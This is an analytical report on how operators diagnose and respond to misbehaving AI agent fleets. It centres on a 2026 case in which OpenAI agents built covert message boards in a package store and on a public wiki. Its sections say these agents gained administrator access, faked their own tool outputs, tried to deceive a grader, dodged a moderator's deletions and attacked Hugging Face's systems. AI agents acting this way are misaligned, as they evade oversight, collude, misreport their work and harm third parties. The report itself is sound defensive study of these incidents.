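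Software built for the newer model may also work badly with the older one. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each release because every model behaves a little differently. It added the brevity instruction for Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, but the instruction also reached older models and made them worse at coding. Anthropic then told its developers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. An outside company has the same problem if its prompts, tests or programs depend on how a particular version phrases its answers. A safe rollback restores a combination of model, prompt and harness that has worked together before.

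Switching models during a task could be riskier still. According to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's safety system had automatically moved the session to the older Opus 4.8 before the deletion. The switch may have contributed to the accident, but one case is not enough to establish that.

Older versions have their own flaws, sometimes including the one the team wants to remove. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded it. Because the habit grew over several generations and was still noticeable in GPT-5.5, going back one version might have made it rarer without ending it. This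 habit was harmless, but a more dangerous one could build up in the same way. The team should test the older version for the failure before restoring it.

A company avoids most of these problems if it finds the flaw before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but also less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. OpenAI gave up the improvement, but no customers depended on it yet.

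### How often companies withdraw agents

Withdrawals may be common. Sinch, which sells communications software to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries for *The AI Production Paradox* (2026). It found that 74% of organisations with customer-facing AI agents in use had been forced to shut one down or roll it back. The figure was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, and Sinch attributes the higher rate to better detection of failures.

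Sinch has a commercial interest in its survey's findings. It sells communications infrastructure, and it concludes that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success better than anything else it measured. The survey's withdrawal figure also combines complete shutdowns with returns to an earlier version, so it does not show how often a rollback fixed anything. The figure itself is uncertain, since 77% of technical leaders reported a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders.

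The reasons for withdrawal are more relevant to diagnosis. The most common was exposure of customer data (31%), followed by false statements from the agent (22%). Another 16% cited a lack of auditability. In a regional brochure, Sinch describes these cases as failures that nobody can fully diagnose because there is no audit trail. Sinch says the organisation then cannot learn from the failure or prove that it has fixed it. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, a second-hand account, presents the 16% as a share of withdrawals. But Sinch's chart includes the 24% of respondents who had no withdrawal, so the figure appears to be a share of everyone surveyed. As a share of withdrawals, it would be about 22%.

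## OpenAI's message boards: clearing the channel, then shutting down the model

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI had a fleet-wide failure among agents in training and evaluation, which served no customers. Training adjusts a model's weights according to how well its instances do their tasks, while evaluation only measures the results. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work separately, but they began leaving messages for one another in a store of software packages. In early July the company emptied the store, but the agents set up new message boards a day after evaluations resumed. Later that month, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI closed the channels and shut down the model behind most of the activity. The case is useful because OpenAI tried both clearing the channel and shutting down the model on the same agents, and published the dates.

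### Notes in a package store

OpenAI ran these agents in sandboxes, many without internet access. It gave them shared credentials for Artifactory, an internal package store, so that they could install software. Agents could also write files there for others to read, so the store worked much like the log-deleting fleet's notes database, although OpenAI never intended this.

The earliest message OpenAI found was from 12 May. In it, an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a protein database file that it needed for its task but could not access. The next day, other agents came across notes like this one and started writing their own.

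In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with cases of disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents attempting ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders understood the channel correctly two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but underestimated how serious it was. Pausing an evaluation delays the results and wastes computing time but interrupts no customer's work, so a pause would have done little harm even if the alert had proved harmless. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

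### An empty store and a new board

The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. The responders took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the known route to administrator rights, and brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July, but 6 July is more reliable because the technical report's log gives an exact time.

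The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not realise that the board existed or how much the agents' messages mattered. The new store still let agents leave messages, but the leaders therefore had no particular reason to check for this.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three researchers work at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them the agents' transcripts and a copy of the main board.

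By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first runs in the data began, agents were exchanging messages through the rebuilt store. At about 23:00 another agent, unaware of those messages, started a second board in a different part of the store by posting a request for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents' activity. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

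### The halt and the shutdown

A large part of the fleet, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process killed the agents. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The board outlasted the agents that built it. A later group found it after 13 July and adopted the first group's method of signing messages to prove who had written them. As with the log-deleting fleet, new instances picked up what the old ones had left behind, even though the old ones had been stopped.

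OpenAI began its own shutdown on 19 July. The table gives its main responses in order.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Type of response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced an alert to the message board and let the evaluation continue | None | Agents went on using the board until the store crashed |
| 5 July | Took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials | Isolation and a snapshot | Agents lost access to the board |
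| 6 July | Opened a rebuilt, empty store with tighter access | Purge, with a patch to the store | The old messages were gone |
| 7 July | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations | Restart | Agents built new boards the next day |
| 19–20 July | Stopped and blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and cut the sandboxes' access to the store | Halt, isolation and withdrawal of the trigger | Agents lost both the tasks and the board |
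| 23–29 July | Shut down the research model's family and locked away its weights | Withdrawal of the model | Staff found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July |

By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model family was shut down, but six days later they found the remaining version. An operator withdrawing a model therefore needs a list of every saved version and the jobs that use it. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped models that were derived from the research model and might have inherited its behavior.

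The late-July measures overlapped too closely for anyone to tell which were necessary. Either blocking ExploitGym or removing the store might have been enough to end the activity. After the break-in, OpenAI had good reason to apply every available fix at once, but doing so left the cause unclear.

### Evidence for contagion

By 11 July, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds switched from other projects to the attack.

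The timing is the strongest evidence that the attack spread through the board. The agents had any shared flaw from the start, so it cannot explain why so many changed projects within hours of a particular post. The 90% figure is weaker evidence because the data cover only agents that used the board, and some of those may have joined the attack only briefly. There is also no comparison group to show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the board.

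In one exchange, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that it should not harm infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI also found agents that read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, but it does not say how many.

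A false belief also spread through the board. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they thought ExploitGym's grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The agent that started the main board passed the false belief on to a newcomer with the same task, which then organised hundreds of agents in attempts to deceive the grader. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the grader worked.

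Some agents could have formed this belief without the board, because they had read the public ExploitGym paper, which describes a grader that does make the check. When two agents share a mistaken idea, one may have copied it from the other, or both may have read the same document. Only a record of what each agent read can show which happened.

Wijk and colleagues could sometimes tell copying from independent invention by reading the agents' written reasoning. On 9 July an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox, and nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent inspected another agent's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the new convention.

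Copying was far more common for a method of faking the output of an agent's own software tools. At least three agents seem to have worked it out early on without it spreading to others. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent posted a ready-made package, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had used some form of the method. The investigators eventually found it in 96 transcripts. Capable agents could invent the method on their own, but sharing instructions made it much more widespread.

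The contagion also spread from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running a different model from the one behind most of the attack used leftover key material to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the attack's main model would have left that material in the store.

### Evidence for a common cause

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

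(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The ratio reflects more than how frustrating the tasks were, because an agent that cannot finish its task may keep running for days and so have longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. But the impossible tasks themselves cause the extra running time, so withdrawing them would probably have reduced both the motive and the opportunity to take part.

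The agents' motives also suggest a common cause. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for a solution or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. If these figures are right, most of the agents already wanted something they thought Hugging Face might hold, and they learned from the board how to get it.

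The new boards of 8 July are even stronger evidence, because agents started two of them separately, within hours, in a store that held no old messages. OpenAI staff told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. In late May, agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's Hugging Face credentials without permission, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

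One agent's reasoning includes both causes. It accepted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many other agents faced the same impossible task, and this one learned through the board what they were doing.

The most likely explanation is that impossible tasks and the model's own habits started the boards, which then spread methods and brought in many more agents. The evidence for the boards' effects is weaker than the evidence for their origin, because nobody has published a comparison with similar agents that never saw a board.

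### How training can turn contagion into a common cause

The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier board existed, so what it read there could have changed its weights, which every later instance shares. An instance that reads a note outside training keeps it only in its context and loses it on restart.

Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to a high score more likely next time. Suppose an agent in training checks the package store for notes, finds a useful answer and completes its task. The training program rewards the whole attempt, including the decision to look for notes. After enough such attempts, the model tends to look for notes whenever it is stuck, even in a new store. If leaving notes also helped, it may start a board where none exists.

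In a simplified model of such training, each agent either checks the store or does not. Let p be the probability that it checks, and let S₁ and S₀ be the success rates with and without checking. The average change in the agent's preference for checking is:

Average change = learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (S₁ − S₀)

Suppose agents that check succeed 50% of the time and the rest 30%. Each attempt then increases the share of agents that check by about 16 times as much when that share is 20% as when it is 1%. An operator that clears the store early can therefore prevent much more learning than one that waits until the habit is common.

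Emptying the store removes the advantage of checking, so S₁ and S₀ become equal and the average change falls to zero. The habit stops growing but remains in the weights. If checking an empty store wastes time, S₁ falls below S₀ and further training slowly weakens the habit. None of this applies during an evaluation, because the weights do not change.

Once the habit is in the weights, the operator has to retrain the model or return to a version saved before the contaminated training began. For OpenAI's message board, that would mean a version from before 12 May or, to be safe, from before 20 April, when agents first wrote a stray file to the store. The operator would also have to clear the store, or the older model could learn the habit again. It would also need to check any training data that the contaminated model had produced for other models. OpenAI plans to filter such data more strictly.

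OpenAI's findings partly support this account. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model and found agents using improvised channels, then receiving rewards that reinforced this. Serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run, but the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. Training seems to have changed how agents used these channels more than how often.

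OpenAI also thinks the habit grew out of training some agents to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes the models extended this behaviour to situations where it had not provided the tool. If so, a common cause was present before the first note, and even a version from before May might improvise a board. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without access to a board, so it is unknown how much the board itself contributed.

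### Did the purge fail because the model was at fault?

The events of 6 to 8 July closely resemble the earlier example in which engineers purge the notes while a faulty model keeps running. It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI should have withdrawn the model instead of clearing the store. But several explanations predict a new board:

| Explanation | What should happen in an empty store | Does it fit 8 July? |
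|---|---|---|
| The old notes alone kept the behaviour going | No new board | No |
| Training had given the model a habit of building boards | A new board | Yes |
| Impossible tasks lead any sufficiently persistent model to seek help | A new board, started by agents with such tasks | Yes |
| Agents found old notes in another channel | A new board after an agent reads them | Possibly, but the main board's founder seems to have had the idea itself |

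The purge rules out the old notes in that store as the only cause, but it doesn't distinguish a flaw in the model from impossible tasks, which need different repairs. If the tasks were the main cause, OpenAI could have withdrawn the unsolved ones or given agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop.

The purge was also a poor test of clearing a channel, because OpenAI reopened the channel along with the store. Agents still needed access to install packages, and that access let them leave messages. If the rebuilt store had prevented agents from writing anything that others could read, neither new board could have existed there, whatever the model had learned.

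Closing the package store would not have closed every channel. Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging messages in several other parts of the store and sharing files through outside services. These channels carried a small share of the traffic while the main board was open, but they might have carried much more if OpenAI had closed the board. Their low use therefore does not show that isolation would have worked.

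About 5% of the agents in the attack used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds to the doubt about where the fault lay. The investigators' search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how many instances of each model OpenAI launched, nobody outside the company can tell whether the research model was more likely to join. But a flaw unique to the research model would not explain why the GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined, unless messages on the board persuaded them.

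OpenAI could separate these explanations with a controlled test. It would give both solvable and unsolved tasks to two versions of the research model, one from before the first board and one from after. Every group would have its own empty store and no route to the internet. If only the later version built boards, the training would be the likely cause. If both versions built them, but only when they had unsolved tasks, the tasks would be the better thing to fix. OpenAI has published no such test, so blaming the model for the failed purge is reasonable but unproven.

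### The public wiki

In the same months, other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The main source is *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the report's timeline. The agents seem to have been doing web research against a time limit, and they left one another answers.

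Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, or nearly 1,900 a day. That is probably too many for a moderator to undo by hand.

The agents also adapted to the deletions. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was removing pages in alphabetical order. They posted a warning and began making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", which would be deleted last. The slow purge gave the agents warning and time to protect their messages. Locking the wiki against new edits before deleting anything would have avoided both problems, but it would also have shut out the wiki's human editors.

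Agents on OpenAI's internal board used a similar prefix, "zz", for their messages. The resemblance is weak evidence that one group copied the other, or that training taught both the same convention, because each prefix had a practical use where it appeared. Wijk and colleagues think the internal agents chose theirs because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so messages beginning with "zz" came first.

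How the agents found this wiki is also unclear. Willison suggests that they were in training, and that reinforcement learning had built knowledge of the site into the model. This would be another case of contagion becoming a common cause. Alternatively, each agent could have independently worked out which kinds of website would accept its posts. The researchers found the wiki after asking Kimi K3, another company's model, about suitable software, and the wiki's software was second on its list of wikis. Models can evidently come up with the same software without ever exchanging a message, though this doesn't explain why so many agents chose the same site.

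#### How many messages there were

Published counts of the activity differ, partly because they measure different things. Willison's count of 13,000 edits covers only the week from 16 June. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits in all, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The two totals are compatible if some edits contained more than one message, but neither account explains the difference. The 3,700 names may not represent 3,700 agents, because one agent can use several names.

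The reported durations differ for a similar reason. Ars Technica's six weeks roughly match the period from the first lists of links on 24 May to the last edits on 2 July. Fortune (2026) says the agents used the wiki for roughly two months, which fits better if counted from the 11 May test edits on a related wiki page.

The moderator's deletions probably also removed part of the record. The agents' backups may have saved some of the deleted text, but they could also make the same message appear twice. The totals are therefore good evidence that there were thousands of posts, but the exact number is uncertain.

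#### Why the posting stopped

Activity fell to zero on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, which is plausible because OpenAI could stop every agent at once, while the moderator could only delete what they wrote.

But the timing does not prove it. The surge began as abruptly as it ended and lasted about a week, which would also fit a large batch of agents that OpenAI launched and that then finished its work. OpenAI might also have ended the run for a reason unrelated to the wiki, or it could have blocked the website but left the agents running, and they might then have moved to another site.

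Agents returned for a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic, so whatever happened on 22 June did not close the channel permanently. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident only weeks earlier. If so, any staff who ended the activity in June either did not pass the news on or did not understand what they had stopped. OpenAI's records of when each run started and ended, and who ended it, could show whether staff intervened.

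### A rare accident or a general tendency

OpenAI regards the Hugging Face incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Its agents had impossible tasks, persisted for a very long time, and read messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity on the German wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident.

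Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a passage Willison quotes, that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack so others could study it.

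Other companies' agents have also built message boards. The law firm Steptoe describes cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agent runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public GitHub repository into a shared board. The training run behind OpenAI's research model therefore cannot fully explain the behavior. OpenAI's agents and those in the UK tests may still have shared a more general cause, such as being persistent and having somewhere to write.

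Volunteers have since found more websites where agents gathered, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), these agents also seem to be OpenAI's. If so, the finds suggest that the company's agents often look for places to communicate, but provide little evidence about how many other developers have the problem.

The disagreement depends partly on whether "rare" refers to one agent or to a whole fleet. A board needs only one founder if other agents can find it and want to join. Suppose just one agent in 10,000 would start one. In a fleet of n independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is:

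1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The risk is about 1% for 100 agents but about 95% for 30,000. A patch that made agents 100 times less likely to found a board, the size of improvement OpenAI reported in its harness and prompt test, would reduce the larger fleet's risk to about 3%. Closing the shared store would also help, because any agent that tried to found a board would have fewer readers.

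## Forensic evidence: what to preserve, and what each response destroys

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the research model or its impossible tasks started July's new message boards, partly because outside investigators lacked some of the records that could show which. Wijk and colleagues still had far more evidence than most incident teams can expect. The gaps in it are a good guide to what an operator should save before purging a store or withdrawing a model.

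### What the investigators had

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of the package store that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the agents' prefix for messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents split each file they shared into an average of about 180 pieces. Reassembled, the 1.2 million items came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

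The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, including its actions, their results and its written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple text search for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in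 the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the likely source of 99 and the exact action behind 93.

The larger set changed the investigators' conclusions. They learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully faked the output of their own tools, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others. Any team with a shared store can run the same check on its own evidence, and should do so before settling on a cause.

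### What each gap cost

#### No unexposed agents

The text search found agents whose transcripts contained the board's address, so it left out agents that had never come across the board. The hundred or so transcripts found only in the first set were also a poor comparison group, because OpenAI had chosen them for signs of the intrusion.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 instances in the log-deleting fleet read the note, and 320 of them deleted their logs, a rate of 80%. If 12 of the other 600 deleted theirs, a rate of 2%, then readers were 40 times as likely to delete their logs, which would be strong evidence of contagion. If 480 of the 600 did, their rate is also 80%, and the note probably made no difference. An investigator who has only the readers' transcripts would see 80% in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

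Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the main board, so there were many to compare with the agents that did. The fairest comparison would be between agents with the same task, because those with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help. Agents on the board often met "exact duplicates" working on the same task as them. Some duplicates may never have found the board, and their transcripts could show what the task and the model produced without the board.

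#### No times for individual actions

An agent cannot have caught a behaviour from a message that it read afterwards. To establish the order of events, the investigators had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that the agent's steps were evenly spaced:

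Estimated time of step k = T₁ + (k / n) × (T₂ − T₁)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the two known times, and n is the number of steps from one to the other. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 30 steps later, 15:00, the formula puts the tenth step at 14:20.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the test was easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster. The investigators warn that estimates can be off by hours where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript.

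Timestamp errors can affect the diagnosis. The evidence that several agents independently started faking tool output depends on the order of events, and the investigators warn that their timestamps for those events may be wrong. OpenAI told them that it could not reconstruct the exact time of every action with the time and computing power it had. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have been much easier.

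#### Resets

The agents' isolated computers sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased recent actions from the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. After one reset, an agent found its own messages there and could not remember sending them.

The investigators estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also ended early, so the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. The missing activity may not be a random sample, because weak evidence suggests that agents caused some of the resets by breaking out of their containers and tampering with their tools. Those are the actions an investigator would most want to see. A log copied off the agent's machine after every action would survive a reset.

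#### Falsified tool results

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and an agent's preparations for faking remained visible in its transcript. But their automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board, and they cannot rule out subtler fakes.

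Agents also edited log files inside their containers. This did not alter the investigators' transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism that the agents do not seem to have reached. The copy of the board is less reliable, because OpenAI made it a day after agents gained administrator access that probably allowed them to change or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in July, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

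#### A model that nobody could run

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether it would build a board when given an impossible task and an empty store. They had to infer its motives from what its instances had written at the time.

Anthropic's experience suggests that relying on models' own statements can mislead investigators. In July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about Claude models that had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, that first diagnosis relied on what the models said they believed. Anthropic revised it in September after restarting models from points in the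 transcripts to see what else they might do, questioning them outside the original situation, and studying their internal activity. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Some of the methods used in the revision require a model that still runs.

### How far to trust the findings

GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, and it also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One analysis agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Other analysis agents left a large amount of data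 out of a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have noticed them.

They were also short of time and could not read much of the analysis from three of the twelve automated searches they ran over all the transcripts. Two of those three searches concerned joint projects and team structures, which are central to contagion.

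Critics say three people were too few for an incident of this size, and that OpenAI had too much control over the work. OpenAI set the period under investigation, could redact any non-public information, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. It also decides whether the same people get access next time. The investigators concede that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report flags. OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data. As Platformer points out, no law required OpenAI to make this much detail public.

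The objection about scope matters more for diagnosis. The agreement excluded two questions about a common cause: how the behaviour arose during training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could follow messages between agents in great detail, but they could not examine the main alternative to contagion to the same depth. Their report is therefore likely to contain more evidence for contagion than for a common cause, whichever mattered more.

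Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### Which record answers which question

The table applies these lessons to a fleet with a shared store. Its entries on what destroys a record mostly follow from how such systems work, and no experiment has tested them.

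| Question | Record that answers it | Response that destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first bad entry? | The store's log of writes, with a separate identity for each instance | A purge or rebuild that also deletes the log |
| Who read it before acting? | A timed log of reads, and each instance's context | A halt or restart that clears contexts |
| Did unexposed instances misbehave? | Transcripts of instances that never read the entry | A clean-up that keeps only the suspicious transcripts |
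| Does the model misbehave with a clean store? | A working copy of the model, its prompt, its harness and the task | Deletion of the weights, or a withdrawal that leaves nobody able to run them |
| Does the store sway a different model? | A snapshot of the store as it was | A purge without a snapshot |
| Which model, prompt and harness ran? | A version label on every run, and a saved copy of each version | A rollback or patch that overwrites the old settings |
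| What was the trigger? | The exact task, web page or tool response that the instance received | Withdrawal of the trigger without keeping a copy |
| Did the agent do what its transcript shows? | Logs from the machines that received its requests | Wiping and reinstalling those machines |

Teams are especially likely to discard the transcripts of healthy instances, because nothing seems to have happened in them. Keeping a random sample of these transcripts is enough. If none of 300 randomly chosen unexposed instances misbehaved, the team can be about 95% confident that the rate of misbehavior among unexposed instances is below 1%. The 1% comes from a rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of clean cases.

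The team also has to keep transcripts long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of Anthropic's four cases happened in January but was discovered only in August. A company that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have lost the evidence by then.

### An order of operations

Responders can stop most of the harm before they destroy anything if they work in this order:

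1. **Isolate.** Suspend the running instances without ending them, so that their contexts survive. Then stop all reading from and writing to the store.
2. **Take a snapshot.** Copy the store with its logs, the instances' contexts and unfinished actions, and the versions of the model, prompt and harness. Put the copy where no agent can reach it.
3. **Revoke access.** Cancel the credentials that the instances used, but keep the accounts and the record of what each one did.
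4. **Purge or roll back.** Change only the live system, leave the snapshot alone, and note the time of each change.
5. **Keep the withdrawn model runnable.** Store it with its prompt and harness, and let only a few named people run it, in a closed environment.

Isolation comes before the snapshot because a store that hundreds of instances are still editing can change while it is being copied. The snapshot comes before revoking credentials because an instance that suddenly loses access may crash or fill its context with failed attempts to get back in. The one exception is when agents are using a stolen password against another company. Responders should then have the password cancelled immediately, because preventing that harm matters more than any evidence they lose.

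Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a similar sequence for a single agent in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. When an alarm passes a set severity, software copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then blocks every permission attached to the agent's role, which is its identity in the cloud, but keeps the role for investigators. It then announces the quarantine so that other workflows can switch to a safe fallback. AWS warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. It also recommends testing the procedure every quarter and requiring more than one person to approve restoring an agent.

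AWS takes the snapshot while the agent still has its access, so the agent can keep acting during the copy. This hardly matters for one agent and a quick copy, but it can be expensive for a fleet under contagion. If harm starts at $10,000 an hour and doubles every hour, as in the earlier example, a 15-minute copy allows about $2,700 of harm if it begins at once and about $44,000 if it begins four hours later. The AWS sequence also has no step for a store that many agents share, so other agents could still read a quarantined agent's notes there.

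OpenAI's response on 5 July followed most of this order. The company preserved the old storage before it opened a rebuilt store, which is probably why it could later describe messages from May. But the outside investigators received only one transcript from before the rebuild and saw no messages from the ten days leading up to it.

Preserved files also helped OpenAI connect its incident to Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had saved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised they might be looking at the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files to protect the people they exposed, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

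### The cost of delay and the danger of keeping things

Preserving evidence need not delay recovery for long. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had the rebuilt store running less than five and a half hours later, even though it preserved the old storage first. A team can build a clean store while it copies the old one.

Pausing the log-deleting fleet costs $12,000 an hour, so a 15-minute snapshot costs $3,000. When contagion and common cause are equally likely, knowing for certain which one occurred is worth $50,000. The snapshot is therefore worth taking if it raises the chance of reaching that certainty by more than 6 percentage points.

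The evidence the team keeps may be harmful, because the message board held stolen credentials, working attack tools and other people's private data. On 19 July, agents reused leftover key material, which shows what can happen when old evidence stays accessible. Cancelling or replacing every credential in a snapshot makes the copies useless without removing them from the record. The team should also limit who can open the snapshot and set a date for deciding whether it still needs the private data.

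An AI that reads the evidence may be influenced by it. Wijk and colleagues worried that transcripts of agents helping one another break rules might make their own analysis agents more inclined to collude. An agent analyzing the log-deleting fleet might take "Project convention: delete test logs" as an instruction. An agent that examines a snapshot should therefore be unable to change it or access the live store, and a person should check a sample of its findings.

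The hardest decision concerns the model. Suppose a test with a clean store costs $20,000 and would settle a diagnosis worth $50,000, but the model might escape and do $10 million of damage. The test is worth running only if the chance of escape is below 0.3%:

(50,000 − 20,000) / 10,000,000 = 0.003

A coding model that deletes logs in a sealed environment probably meets that condition, but a model whose instances have escaped a sandbox and broken into another company may not. Average harm is the wrong measure for irreparable damage anyway.

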